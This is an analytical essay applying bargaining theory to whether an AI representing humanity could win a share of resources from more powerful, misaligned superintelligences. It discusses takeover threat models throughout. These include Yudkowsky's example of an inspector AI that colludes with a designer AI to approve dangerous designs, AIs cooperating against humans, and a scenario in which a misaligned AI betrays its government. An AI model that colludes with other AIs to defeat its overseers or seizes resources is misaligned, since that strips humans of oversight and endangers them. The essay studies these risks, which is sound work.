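# Does a seat in negotiations among superintelligences give humanity leverage if it has no power of its own?

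## The proposal, the objection and the terms of the question

Writers on advanced AI call a future "multipolar" if it contains several superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than people at nearly everything, and none of them rules the rest. These systems might well have different goals, and they would have a reason to negotiate over resources, since fighting would waste some of what they were fighting over. One hope for human survival in such a world is that an AI acting for humanity joins the negotiations and secures a share for humans because the others can predict it and rely on its word. The objection is that being predictable and trustworthy may earn nothing for a party that has little to offer or threaten with.

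Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks humans would have no part in such a deal. His essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Item 34 is about a world with humanity and twenty superintelligences that have different goals. He thinks the obvious equilibrium, a state in which no party can do better by changing only its own behaviour, is one where "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

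His reason is that people cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. That matters because code can take the place of trust. If two programs can read each other's code, or at least estimate well how the other works, each can adopt the rule "cooperate if the other's code shows that it will cooperate too" and confirm that the other follows it. A human cannot confirm this and has no readable code to show in return.

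In the next item, Yudkowsky gives the example of two AIs that humans have set to work against each other. One designs nanotechnology and secretly wants a universe full of staples. The other inspects the designs for danger and secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits itself to sharing half the universe with any inspector that approves its designs, and the inspector verifies the commitment and approves them. Yudkowsky adds that the need to verify "excludes human-level intelligences".

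Others have reached the same conclusion. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* starts from a world in which no AI lab has a clear lead, or in which one lab runs several AGIs (artificial general intelligences, roughly as capable as people in all areas) in the hope of playing them off against each other. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a review by a LessWrong contributor who signs as lc, is harsh on Yudkowsky's essay as a whole, which lc thinks rests on vague adjectives such as "sufficiently powerful". Yet lc marks the group of items that includes this one with a plain tick of agreement. The tick is weak evidence, and lc claims no expertise in the field.

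### Sending an AI instead

An obvious reply is that people need not take part in person. An AI that humans have built and can trust could read the others' code, let them read its own and make commitments that they can verify. The equilibrium would then have twenty-one cooperators. One respondent in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), which collects the views of eight researchers, answered item 34 in roughly this way. The respondent marked it "Unclear", doubting that it posed an unusually hard case of corrigibility (an AI's readiness to let its operators correct it) "for the AI we'd use to help us". If people can build an AI that stays on their side, they can also have it coordinate with other AIs.

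That deals with the comprehension problem, if such a helper exists. But Yudkowsky introduced his reason with an "e.g.", and his own story of the staples and the paperclips contains another reason. Mutual legibility made the bargain possible, but the designer offered the inspector half the universe because the designs could not go ahead without the inspector's approval. If that approval were not needed, the designer would have no reason to offer the inspector anything, however clever and honest it was. An AI that speaks for humanity could easily be in that position, able to follow the negotiation but not needed by the others.

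### The terms, by way of a house sale

In *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, Muthoo (2000) imagines a seller, Aruna, who will take no less than £50,000 for her house, and a buyer, Mohan, who will pay up to £70,000. Any price in between leaves both of them better off. The £20,000 difference is the *surplus*, the total the parties gain by agreeing. If they are equally impatient, they will probably split it evenly and settle on £60,000. If Mohan is desperate for a house and Aruna is in no hurry, the price ends up nearer £69,000.

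The *disagreement point* is the set of payoffs that the parties receive if the negotiation fails. In Muthoo's example, Aruna is selling a house to Mohan, and their talks end if the housing market picks up before they agree. Aruna would then sell to somebody else at a profit of £3,000, and Mohan would find another house and come out £7,000 ahead. Neither will accept less than that from their own deal, so only £10,000 of the original £20,000 surplus is left to bargain over, and an even split of it puts the price at £58,000. If Aruna's fallback profit were £8,000, the same even split would put the price at £60,500. She would get more without haggling any better, because she would have less to lose if the talks failed.

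An *outside option* is an alternative that a party can leave the negotiation to take, and it affects the price differently. Suppose Mohan is offering Aruna £60,000 and another buyer has made her a firm offer of £59,000. The lower offer doesn't raise Mohan's price, because he knows she would rather sell to him. If the other buyer offered £65,000, Mohan would have to match it to make the purchase. Among superintelligences, the outside option to worry about is seizure, where the strong party stops negotiating and takes the resources.

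A *threat* is a declared intention to hurt another party, at a cost to oneself, if that party does not concede. Aruna might threaten to burn the house down unless Mohan pays £69,000. Mohan can ignore her if he thinks she would rather take his £60,000 than burn the house. The size of the threatened harm makes no difference if nobody expects her to carry it out. Muthoo illustrates this with a corrupt policeman who catches a thief with a stolen million dollars. They settle on a bribe of half a million, however severe the legal penalty for theft, because the thief knows the policeman would get nothing by reporting him.

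In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) describes how a negotiator can make such a declaration believable by *commitment*, which means voluntarily and irreversibly giving up some freedom of choice. In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 or forfeit $5,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet works only if the seller can see it. A representative has the same advantage if their instructions set a limit and their directors cannot meet for months to change it.

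Schelling argued that intelligence, money and military strength do not always help in a negotiation, and that weakness sometimes does. A government too weak to control its own balance of payments may receive aid that a competent one would not. But the buyer's bet in his example gets the buyer the best price within the range that both sides prefer to no deal, without widening that range. If the seller had valued the house at $17,000, the same bet would have prevented the sale.

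Everything else depends on the last distinction, between a seat, leverage and independent power. Suppose Aruna's brother joins the negotiations over the house. Both sides hear him out, he can make and receive offers, and everybody believes what he says. He has a *seat*, but the sale would go through at the same price without him. Now suppose instead that he owns half the house and the buyer needs his signature. He may have no savings, no other buyer and no use for half a house, yet the others would lose their whole gain from the sale if they refused him. That gives him *leverage*, the ability to make others concede more because they would lose something by refusing. *Independent power* means resources or capabilities that a party can fall back on, or use to impose something on others, without anyone's consent. Savings would count, and so would friends willing to occupy the house by force.

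So a party can have leverage without power of its own. The brother has some leverage, but only because a court would refuse to recognise a sale without his signature. It is harder to say whether humanity's AI could hold anything like that signature when the other parties may be stronger than any court.

### The sceptical argument

Let H be the representative, an AI that faithfully pursues human interests in negotiations with other superintelligences. Let S, the strong party, represent those others as a single superintelligence that does not care about humans and could take most or all of the resources without an agreement. The argument against expecting much from a seat has four premises.

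1. A party's share is its fallback plus some part of the surplus that needs its consent.
2. A representative without power has a fallback near zero.
3. The others lose almost nothing by leaving it out, so hardly any surplus needs its consent.
4. Being reliable changes none of this. It raises neither H's fallback nor what the others lose by leaving H out.

Therefore H's share is near zero.

The losses from a seizure limit what H can gain by bargaining. Suppose the resources in dispute total 100 units, and S could seize them all but would destroy 2 units in the process. The disagreement point is then 98 for S and 0 for H. Agreement saves the 2 units, and if the parties split them evenly, S ends up with 99 and H with 1. H would do slightly better if it could visibly bind itself to refuse anything under 1.9, because S would still gain by accepting (98.1 against 98). But no commitment gets H more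 than the 2 units a seizure would destroy.

If H's fallback stays at zero but S could get only 70 units without H's cooperation, the surplus is 30 and an even split gives H 15, even though H has gained no independent power. H is then in the same position as the brother with the signature. The objection therefore depends mostly on the premise that the others lose almost nothing by leaving H out, and a defender of the proposal would do well to challenge that premise.

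If S could not trust H to keep an agreement, S might not make one, and H would get 0 instead of 1. So reliability may well decide whether H gets that 1, but according to the fourth premise, reliability cannot raise the 1 to 15.

Yudkowsky gives reasons for the premises about H's fallback and the others' losses, though he does not set them out in this form. He expects that losing a conflict with a far more capable system would look like everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second, which puts H's fallback at about nothing. He also says that an AI need not hate people to harm them, since it could use their atoms for something else and would forgo that use by leaving them alive. On this view, S loses nothing by excluding humans and even gains slightly. These claims rest on his picture of how capable superintelligences would be, which bargaining theory cannot check.

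A share "near zero" could still be enough for humanity to survive. If the 100 units are all the resources a superintelligence could ever reach, including other stars, a thousandth of one unit might keep the Earth habitable. The sceptic can grant this and still ask why S would hand over even that much, when nothing in its situation obliges it to.

Everything that follows assumes that H is faithful and competent, meaning that it wants what is good for humans and negotiates as well as any other party, and that the others know this. This is a large assumption. Yudkowsky thinks that nobody has a general method for putting particular inner properties into an AI or for verifying that they are there, and his example of a paperclip-loving inspector shows what an unfaithful representative would do with its seat. The assumption separates the question of whether humanity could get such a representative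 from the question of whether having one would give it leverage. If H still gets nothing, the reason cannot be that it betrayed humans or misread the others' code.

The section on how bargaining theory divides a surplus between unequal parties covers premise 1 and the formulas behind it. Premise 2 depends on what happens when talks fail, which threats can change, so the section on threats and the rules that resist them is the most relevant to it. Three sections test premise 3 by examining what the others might lose without H. They cover what a representative could offer, what a vote or veto is worth and who would enforce it, and whether a small party can profit when the twenty superintelligences split into rival coalitions instead of acting as a single S. The section on being predictable and cooperative covers premise 4. It includes an argument by Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's,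 that even agents who use logical decision theory would have no reason to share with humans. Such agents choose as if settling what their decision procedure outputs wherever anyone runs or predicts it. The section on why the strong might give a share they do not owe does not dispute premises 2 to 4, but considers whether premise 1 is incomplete, since a party can also receive what nobody had to concede.

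## How bargaining theory divides a surplus between unequal parties

The sceptical argument starts from the claim that a party gets its fallback plus some part of the surplus that needs its consent. Economists have several formulas for the size of that part, and most give weak parties more than one might expect. H can have no fallback and still get half of the 100 units, as long as S has no good way of getting them without H.

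### Nash's solution

The standard formula comes from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He asked how much two people should expect to get when they can gain by cooperating in more than one way. He assumed that they are highly rational, equally good at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences, and that neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. The last assumption rules out seizure, so anyone who applies his solution to S and H has to decide how to account for it.

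Nash measured what each party gets in *utility*, a number that represents how much the party wants an outcome. The numbers come from choices between gambles. If Mr Smith is indifferent between a Buick for certain and a coin toss that wins him either a Cadillac or nothing, then a Buick has half the utility of a Cadillac for him. The zero point and the units are arbitrary, so Nash set each party's zero at the outcome in which they do not cooperate. He then required the agreement to meet four conditions:

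1. The parties never settle on an agreement if another one would make both of them better off.
2. If their situations are interchangeable, they gain equally.
3. If some of the agreements they did not choose become unavailable, they still choose the same one.
4. Changing the units of one party's utility does not change the agreement.

The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains. A party's gain is what it gets minus what it would have had without a deal.

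The proof uses units in which the agreement with the largest product gives each party a gain of 1. No available agreement can then give them a total gain above 2. If one did, the parties could combine it with the 1-and-1 agreement in a lottery whose product is above 1. If every pair of gains adding up to 2 or less were available, the parties' situations would be interchangeable, so by the first two conditions they would choose 1 each. By the third condition, they would still choose 1 each when only the actual agreements are available.

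In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap belongings without using money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives up a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his. The product of these gains is 60, and no other swap gives a higher one. Bill's larger number doesn't mean he got the better deal, because different units would turn Jack's 5 into 50. When the parties can pay each other in money, and each values every extra pound equally, the solution gives both the same profit.

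Suppose first that S and H are dividing 100 units, that each values every unit equally, and that neither can get any without the other. The product of their gains is 50 × 50 = 2,500 for an even split, 2,400 for a 60–40 split, and only 99 for a 99–1 split. So H gets 50 units even though its fallback is zero. This would be true even if S owned a thousand other planets, because it would keep them whether or not the talks succeeded.

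If d_S and d_H are the two disagreement payoffs, the general formula is:

H's share = d_H + (100 − d_S − d_H) / 2

H's poor fallback therefore leaves it with a small share only when S has a good fallback. With d_H at zero, H gets 50 if d_S is 0, 30 if d_S is 40, and 1 if d_S is 98. In each case, both parties would lose the same amount if the talks failed. At the 99–1 split, for example, S would drop from 99 to 98 and H from 1 to 0.

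*Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) models two players who divide a pie and each choose how tough to be. Toughness wins a larger share but makes a breakdown more likely, and the player with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown. That player therefore has less reason to be tough, and the only stable result is an even split. The players would reach this split even if they cared only about themselves and not about fairness.

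Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a set of four conditions that omits the third of Nash's and also leads to a unique solution. Their rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. When S and H value every unit equally, the result is the same as Nash's. If neither has a fallback, each could gain at most 100 and gets 50. If S has a fallback of 98, each could gain at most 2 and gains 1.

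### What delay does to the shares

Nash described the agreement but not how the parties reach it. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, modeled a procedure for reaching it. Two players take turns proposing a division until one accepts the other's proposal, with no limit on the number of rounds. They have a reason to agree because each loses something by delaying.

Suppose two players take turns proposing how to split 100 units, and for both of them a unit received one round later is worth only 0.9 of a unit now. Let X be the share of whoever is making the offer. The other player could refuse and get X in the next round, which is worth 0.9X now, so the proposer only has to offer 0.9X. The two shares add up to 100, so the proposer gets 52.6 and the other player gets 47.4. If the rounds are so short that a unit loses only a thousandth of its value in each, the proposer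 gets 50.03, and the advantage of going first nearly disappears. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) shows more generally that as the loss from each delay shrinks, the result of alternating offers approaches Nash's solution, provided the right disagreement point is chosen.

In the alternating-offers model, H could also do badly even though S needs its consent. If H's value for a delayed unit falls three times as fast as S's, H's share drops from 50 to 25. The effect is harsher if each party instead loses a fixed amount per round. If S loses 1 unit per round and H loses 2, S gets all 100 when it makes the first offer, and H gets only 1 when H makes the first offer. A small difference in losses from waiting can therefore leave H with almost nothing, at least in this version of the model.

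It is hard to say which version would describe H's situation. An AI can wait as long as another AI can, but the people it represents might not be able to, for example if S were using up the Earth's resources during the talks.

Bargaining theory can predict less when there are more than two players, as with the twenty superintelligences in Yudkowsky's example. When two players alternate offers, the theory predicts one division. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), describes a three-player game in which every possible division can be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough. Treating all the other superintelligences as a single player, S, avoids this problem but assumes that they act as one.

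### When S can take 98 units by itself

In the earlier example, where seizure destroys 2 units, S's disagreement payoff was set at 98, which left H with 1. But if seizure is instead an outside option, like the rival offer for Aruna's house, it should affect the division only if S would rather seize than accept what it would otherwise get.

Without the option to seize, S would get 50. Seizing would give S 98, so H has to match that and is left with 2. If 98 were S's disagreement payoff instead, H would get 1.

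S can't insist on 99. If it demands 99 and threatens to seize the resources otherwise, H can offer 98.1, and S will prefer to accept because carrying out the threat would get it only 98. H can make the same reply to any demand above 98, but S really would leave if H offered less than 98. Making the first offer helps S slightly if the rounds are long. When a unit loses a tenth of its value per round, S can ask for 98.2, because the 2 units H would get in the next round are worth only 1.8 to it now. This advantage shrinks toward zero as the rounds get shorter.

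The choice between the two treatments matters more when seizure is less attractive:

| What S gets by seizing | H's share if this is S's disagreement payoff | H's share if this is S's outside option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 30 | 50 |
| 70 | 15 | 30 |
| 98 | 1 | 2 |

Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, explain the mathematical difference between a disagreement payoff and an outside option. In both cases, the parties choose the split that maximises a product. If 98 is S's disagreement payoff, they subtract it from S's share before multiplying, and the product is largest when S gets 99. If 98 is S's outside option, they multiply the full shares but exclude any agreement that gives S less than 98. That product shrinks as S's share rises above 50, so the best remaining agreement gives S exactly 98.

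The right treatment depends on what S receives while the parties disagree. If S already occupies the territory and can use 98 of the units during the talks, it loses little by prolonging them, so 98 is its disagreement payoff and H gets 1. If the resources lie idle during the talks and S has to end the talks to seize anything, 98 is an outside option and H gets 2. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* gives the example of a strike, where the right starting point for a wage negotiation is what the two sides live on during the strike.

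In a third case, S and H are patient, but something beyond their control might end the talks at any moment. If S would then get 98 and H nothing, those payoffs are the disagreement point, and H again gets 1.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, compared the two treatments with real bargainers. Under the conventional prediction, which they called "split-the-difference", each bargainer gets the value of their outside option plus an equal share of what is left. Under their own prediction, "deal-me-out", an outside option makes no difference unless someone would otherwise take it. Deal-me-out performed well compared with split-the-difference.

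This is decent evidence about people but weaker evidence about superintelligences. People may split things evenly out of a sense of fairness, and deal-me-out also predicts an even split whenever the outside option is worth less than half. The argument that S would gain nothing by carrying out its threat is a better reason to expect it to behave this way.

That argument depends on when S can leave. In the standard model, S can leave only after refusing an offer from H, so H always has a last chance to offer 98. If S could also leave immediately after H refused S's offer, S could demand 99 and call the offer final. Shaked found that this version has several equilibria, and that H believes the ultimatum in some and ignores it in others. Superintelligences that can bind themselves in advance could make such an ultimatum believable, as the section on threats discusses.

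### When S might lose

So far S has known exactly what it would get by force. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when fighting is costly and they could agree in advance on whatever division the war would produce. He treated war as a lottery that both sides pay to enter. For example, two people dividing $100 could fight over it at a cost of $20 each, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 on average to each of them, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

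For S and H, let p be the probability that S would win and take all 100 units, and let c_S and c_H be what the conflict would cost each of them. Fighting is worth 100p − c_S to S and 100(1 − p) − c_H to H. A peaceful agreement saves both costs, so the surplus is c_S + c_H. Putting these into Nash's formula gives:

H's share = 100(1 − p) + (c_S − c_H) / 2

H gets what it could expect to win, plus half the difference between the two costs. Here are three cases:

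- If S is as likely to lose as to win (p = 0.5) and a conflict would cost each side 10, H gets 50.
- If p is 0.99 and a conflict would cost S 2 and H 1, H gets 1.5. One unit comes from its small chance of winning and the other half-unit from its being cheaper for H to fight than for S.
- If p is 0.9999 and the costs are 0.1 for S and 0.01 for H, H gets 0.055.

In the last two cases, fighting is worth zero to H, so it gets a share only because a conflict would cost S something. As S's advantage grows, its chance of losing and its costs are both likely to shrink, so H's share falls through both parts of the formula.

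The formula uses war as the disagreement point. Fearon called war an "outside option", and H does better if it is treated as one. In the 0.99 case, S would get 97 by fighting, so the settlement gives S 97 and H 3. In the 0.9999 case, H gets 0.11. In the even case, H still gets 50, because neither side would leave an even split for a war worth 40.

The distinction matters most if H would suffer badly in a conflict, and a war with a superintelligence could cause human extinction. If p stays at 0.99 and c_S at 2, but H regards the conflict as costing it the equivalent of 50 units, the formula gives H a share of −23. Since H can't hand over units it doesn't have, S takes all 100, and H is still glad to have avoided the war. If war is an outside option instead, H keeps its 3 units, because S would get only 97 by fighting and H's suffering doesn't raise that number. A faithful representative cares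 a great deal about avoiding a war, and how much this weakens it depends on whether S could credibly threaten to start one that would leave S worse off.

Fearon's result requires the parties to roughly agree on the odds. If each side in his $100 example were sure of winning, each would expect $80 from a war and no division could satisfy both. He thought that states can fail to resolve such disagreements because they have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. Superintelligences that can inspect each other might have less trouble with this, but more with his other explanation, that a state may be unable to commit itself to a deal. If S and H settle when p is 0.99 and S later becomes strong enough to make it 0.9999, S will have promised 1.5 units to H, which could now bargain for only 0.055. Unless something binds S to the old terms, it has an obvious reason to reopen them.

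### Whether strength also decides the surplus

In Nash's formula, power affects the disagreement point, but the surplus is then divided equally. Esteban and Sákovics (2008), in *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict*, thought this was inconsistent. They reasoned that if strength determines what the parties would get by fighting over everything, it should also affect how the parties divide what fighting would waste.

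Esteban and Sákovics give the example of two siblings who have inherited ten euros. If they went to court, legal fees would take seven, the sibling with the better lawyer would get two, and the other would get one. Nash's solution gives them 5.5 and 4.5. In Esteban and Sákovics's solution, the siblings first agree to take two euros and one euro, since neither would accept less. If they went to court over the remaining seven, they would again get two and one, and lose four. So they agree on these amounts too, and repeat the process with what is left. The stronger sibling ends up with 6.67 euros and the weaker with 3.33, the same two-to-one ratio as in court.

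Applying this reasoning to S and H leaves H worse off than anything above. Suppose S can seize any disputed amount and lose only 2 per cent of it. The parties agree that S gets 98 of the 100 units, since it could take them anyway. S could then seize the remaining 2 and keep 98 per cent of them, so they agree that it gets another 1.96. H never has anything to claim, and its share shrinks to zero as the process repeats.

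The weak point is the assumption that a fight over the remainder would take resources only in proportion to what is at stake. If most of the resources used in a conflict go into starting it, S would not use 2 units to win 1.96, and the process would stop after its first step. H would then have some claim on the two remaining units. For seizures that do take fewer resources as the stakes get smaller, Esteban and Sákovics give a reason to doubt that H could count on even half the surplus.

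### Diminishing returns

All these examples assume that S and H each value every unit equally. A representative of humans probably wouldn't. The first few units might keep people alive and the next few make them comfortable, while the ninetieth would add little.

Suppose that H's utility is the square root of its units, so that 25 units are worth 5 to it and 100 are worth 10. H would then be just as happy with 25 units for certain as with a coin toss for all 100, whereas S would want 50. Neither gets anything if they fail to agree. If h is the number of units H gets, Nash's solution maximises √h × (100 − h), which is largest at h = 33.3. H gets a sixth of the total less than it would in an equal split because it is more afraid of getting nothing. Rasmusen likewise found that the more risk-averse player gets the smaller share in his model. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives H slightly more,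 38.2 units.

The loss grows with the strength of the preference. If H's utility were the tenth root of its units, 100 units would be worth only about 1.6 times as much to it as a single unit, and Nash's solution would give it 9.1. This is closer to a representative that wants humanity to survive and is not very interested in anything else. It can satisfy its main wish cheaply, and S can take advantage of that. A superintelligence that wants as many paperclips as possible would have no such weakness, since the last paperclip is as good to it as the first. (If S were the one with diminishing returns and H valued every unit equally, H would get 66.7.)

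People could in theory send a representative that valued every unit equally, and it would hold out for 50. But it would also be willing to accept a coin toss between 100 units and extinction in place of a certain 50 units, which most people would not want from someone negotiating for them.

Diminishing returns make less difference if S can seize 98 units. When 98 is S's disagreement payoff, an H with square-root utility gets 0.67 units instead of the 1 it would get with linear utility. When 98 is S's outside option, H still gets 2, because the outside option already fixes S's share at 98. The section on why the strong might give a share they do not owe discusses whether shares this small would be enough for humanity.

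### A deal between two AIs in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, contains a bargain of this kind. In the ending where the United States slows its AI development, the Americans have an AI that faithfully serves its operators, and China has a misaligned one. The two AIs negotiate a deal that gives the American side most of the resources in space. The Chinese AI gets some of them in return for betraying its own government and cooperating with the American side.

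The story divides the resources roughly by power, and the faithful AI does well because it belongs to the stronger side, which has more computing power. The misaligned AI is in H's position but still gets a share, because it can offer the Americans help against a government that trusts it, which they would find hard to get without its consent. In the worlds that worry Yudkowsky, the positions are reversed, and a weak AI working for humans would need something comparable to offer S.

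## What humanity's representative could offer

Three things determine whether anything H might offer would be worth as much to S as the Chinese AI's help was to the Americans: whether S values it, whether S can take it without consent, and whether S can get it more easily elsewhere.

The answers affect H's share by changing what S could get alone. Suppose S can produce 80 of the 100 units by itself, and the other 20 depend on something H controls. By Nash's formula, H gets 10. If S could seize it and still make 15 of the 20 units, S's fallback would be 95 and H would get 2.5. If S could make a substitute using 2 units, its fallback would be 98 and H would get 1. H would still get 1 if what it controls were worth 60 units to S instead of 20, because S would still need only 2 units to replace it.

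### Human labour and comparative advantage

The most obvious thing people could offer is work, and the usual argument that it might keep its value is based on *comparative advantage*. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less by doing the task than the other party would, even if it is worse at it.

Suppose a superintelligence S can design 100 circuits or clean 50 solar panels in an hour, while a person can design 1 circuit or clean 5 panels. S is better at both, but cleaning 5 panels would take it six minutes, in which it could design 10 circuits. The same job would take the person an hour, in which they could design only 1. If S gives the person 4 circuits for cleaning the panels, S gains 6 circuits and the person gains 3.

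The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that trading is better than leaving each other alone. S could also take the land, energy and food that keep people alive. Suppose a person's work is worth 10 to S, and the resources supporting that person would yield S 1,000 in another use. S would gain at most 10 from trading for the work, even if it paid nothing, and 1,000 from taking the resources. Trade is therefore S's best choice only if it can't take them. In that case the person is in a strong position, but more as an owner of resources than as a worker, since S might pay several hundred for the resources and not buy the work at all.

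Working horses in Britain could offer only their labour. Their number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine had taken over much of their work. All of them could have stayed in work at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have covered the cost of their feed.

S can also add to its own workforce. In the example, it would trade up to 10 circuits for clean panels because its time is scarce. If it could run a small machine that cleaned 5 panels for half a circuit, it would offer a person no more than that for the same work, and the person would do better to stay home and design a circuit. Textbook examples hold the number of workers on each side fixed, which is a reasonable simplification for two countries but a poor one for software that can copy itself.

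Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, are more hopeful. They think people might remain better than AIs at some tasks for longer than many expect. Evolution fitted human brains to a messy physical world, training data may be hard to get in some fields, and AIs that learned from human writing might prefer that humans do certain things. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could leave some human work worth buying even when AIs are better at everything. They don't claim this would last forever.

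Humanity's representative might offer its own work instead of human labour. Its work would be better, since it is as capable as the other AIs, but another superintelligence could run an extra copy of itself and would not have to give that copy's earnings to humans.

### Why people don't trade with ants

One reply to sceptics, who often say that a superintelligence would no more trade with people than people trade with ants, is that people would trade with ants if they could talk to them. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, carry glue into cracks and drive other insects off crops. A colony of a million eats perhaps $3 worth of sugar a day, and for $5 it could probably keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, whereas a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. People could not get these services by force, since killing the ants would yield almost nothing of value. The obstacle is that people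 cannot tell ants what they want or make a bargain that the ants will remember five minutes later.

If that is right, a representative could be very valuable. People can already talk to AIs, but H could also follow proposals that no human would understand, work out which parts people could carry out, and make sure they did. Any trade that would otherwise fail for lack of communication would then depend on H, so H could claim part of the gain.

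Trade requires that the two sides can communicate, that the other side keeps its bargains and can do something useful, and that there is no more efficient way to get the same thing done. Humanity's representative could help with communication and bargains, but it couldn't stop a superintelligence from finding a more efficient alternative. Someone who understood ants well enough to hire them might also be able to breed ants that ate less and worked harder, roughly as people bred dogs from wolves. If a superintelligence wanted electricity, plenty of people would agree to pedal generators in return for food, but it would get more electricity by burning the food.

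Ants can do things that people can't, such as walking through a narrow pipe, but there may come a time when humans can do nothing that S cannot do better.

Replacing people would take S some time and materials, so it would have reason to pay for human services until it had finished. It would never pay more than the replacement would cost. H could therefore ask for the most early on, when S has few robots and factories of its own.

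### A game in which contracts prevent a war

Salib and Goldstein, a legal scholar and a philosopher, think that the gains from trade could be large enough to keep the peace. They start with a game between humans and AIs in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. For humans, attacking means shutting an AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. For AIs, it means disempowering humans permanently. Under present law, an AI is its owner's property, so the owner may shut it down at any time and the AI has a reason to strike first. The payoffs are:

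| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans ignore AIs** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Only the order of the numbers matters. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does (5,000 instead of 3,000, or 1,000 instead of 0), so both attack and each get 1,000. A peace treaty can't prevent this, because the victim of a breach would have no court left to sue in.

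Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and bring tort claims, as corporations already can. Courts could then enforce small trades, such as a new vaccine in return for some computing power. In an example trade, each side gets a payoff of 3 if both keep the agreement. Without a court, either side could get 5 by cheating while the other keeps it, so neither would trade and each would get 1. Damages reduce the payoff from cheating to 2, so both sides keep the agreement.

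A party can attack only once, for a gain of 5,000, but it can go on trading for a gain of 3 each time. After 1,667 trades, each side has made 5,001, more than it would have made by attacking.

This is an elegant way to make a dangerous choice safer, but it is less secure than it looks. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a party that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading. The two sides would need some reason to trust each other before they started trading. Salib and Goldstein also leave out discounting, the lower value a party puts on later gains, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. That is true only if the discounting is light. If each trade is worth a thousandth less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000 today. For the series to be worth more than 5,000, the loss per trade must be below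 0.06 per cent, which is plausible if the parties trade thousands of times a day.

A more serious problem is the assumption that the attacker gets nothing after its 5,000. Suppose the AIs could win the war and then build machines to do what humans used to do for them. If the machines gave them 2 per round, peaceful trade would need more than 5,000 rounds to catch up. If the machines gave them 3, it would never catch up.

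Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if humans have nothing to offer, because the AIs would then do best to seize everything at once. Trading resources alone would only delay the seizure until the AIs had bought them. Salib and Goldstein also limit the argument to "moderately powerful" AIs, which might win a war against humans but would take a real risk by starting one. S is closer to what they call a high-power system, which may need nothing from humans and have nothing to fear from them.

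Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence between people. For instance, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less conflict between the two communities today. But neither community could replace the other with machines, as superintelligences might be able to do with humans.

### Peace, knowledge and institutions

H could also offer to prevent a fight. S would value this if resistance would destroy things it wants and it can't force a peaceful surrender. The conflict-cost formula already includes the value of this offer, which is small if S would lose little by fighting. S may also be able to get the same result with smaller losses by waiting until it is stronger or by striking without warning.

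In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could build a "dead hand", a system that would automatically destroy resources valuable to AIs if an AI takeover succeeded. If this raised the damage from a seizure from 2 units to 30, H's share under Nash's formula would rise from 1 to 15. But H would then be offering not to do harm, and S might have good reasons to refuse to give anything in return. Similarly, if an ant colony offered to leave a kitchen for $1, the householder might regard it as extortion even if poisoning the colony would cost $20. The section on threats discusses this problem.

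Local knowledge is a friendlier offer. An AI that had just gained power might want to know how an old power station behaves in cold weather, or which official can get a shipment through a port. It could copy written knowledge without asking anyone. It could not so easily take what people know from experience, but it could buy that knowledge from them individually. Humanity's representative would have leverage only if it spoke for nearly all of these people and they refused to make separate deals. Even then, the AI would need to buy each answer only once.

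Institutions such as electricity companies, chip factories and ports are harder to copy, because they depend on many people continuing to work together. Suppose the AIs in Salib and Goldstein's first game relied on people to run their power supply and extend their data centres, and people relied on the AIs in turn. A one-sided attack might then be worth 3,000 to the attacker instead of 5,000, and peace might be worth 4,000 to each side. Even without contracts, neither side would want to attack if it expected the other to be peaceful.

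This advantage would disappear as the AIs built their own power stations and repair robots. The most valuable things people could offer may therefore be those they control at the start, including freedom for an AI that they still keep confined (the section on being predictable and cooperative considers that exchange). H would have to trade them early for something that S couldn't later take back.

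### Thompson's model of future output

Thompson (2025) argues in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* that even a very powerful, misaligned AI might leave people with something, because it cannot steal what they have not yet made. The argument draws on older economic work about bandits and kings.

Thompson imagines an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible, gives human welfare no weight, and needs zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. In the benchmark case, humans can punish theft, for instance by cutting off the AI's electricity or computing power. They will do so if punishing the theft harms them less than letting it pass. If the AI expects them to, it buys the zinc, because it prefers that to stealing it and being punished. Thompson then supposes the AI is too strong to punish and considers three cases, each worse for humans than the last.

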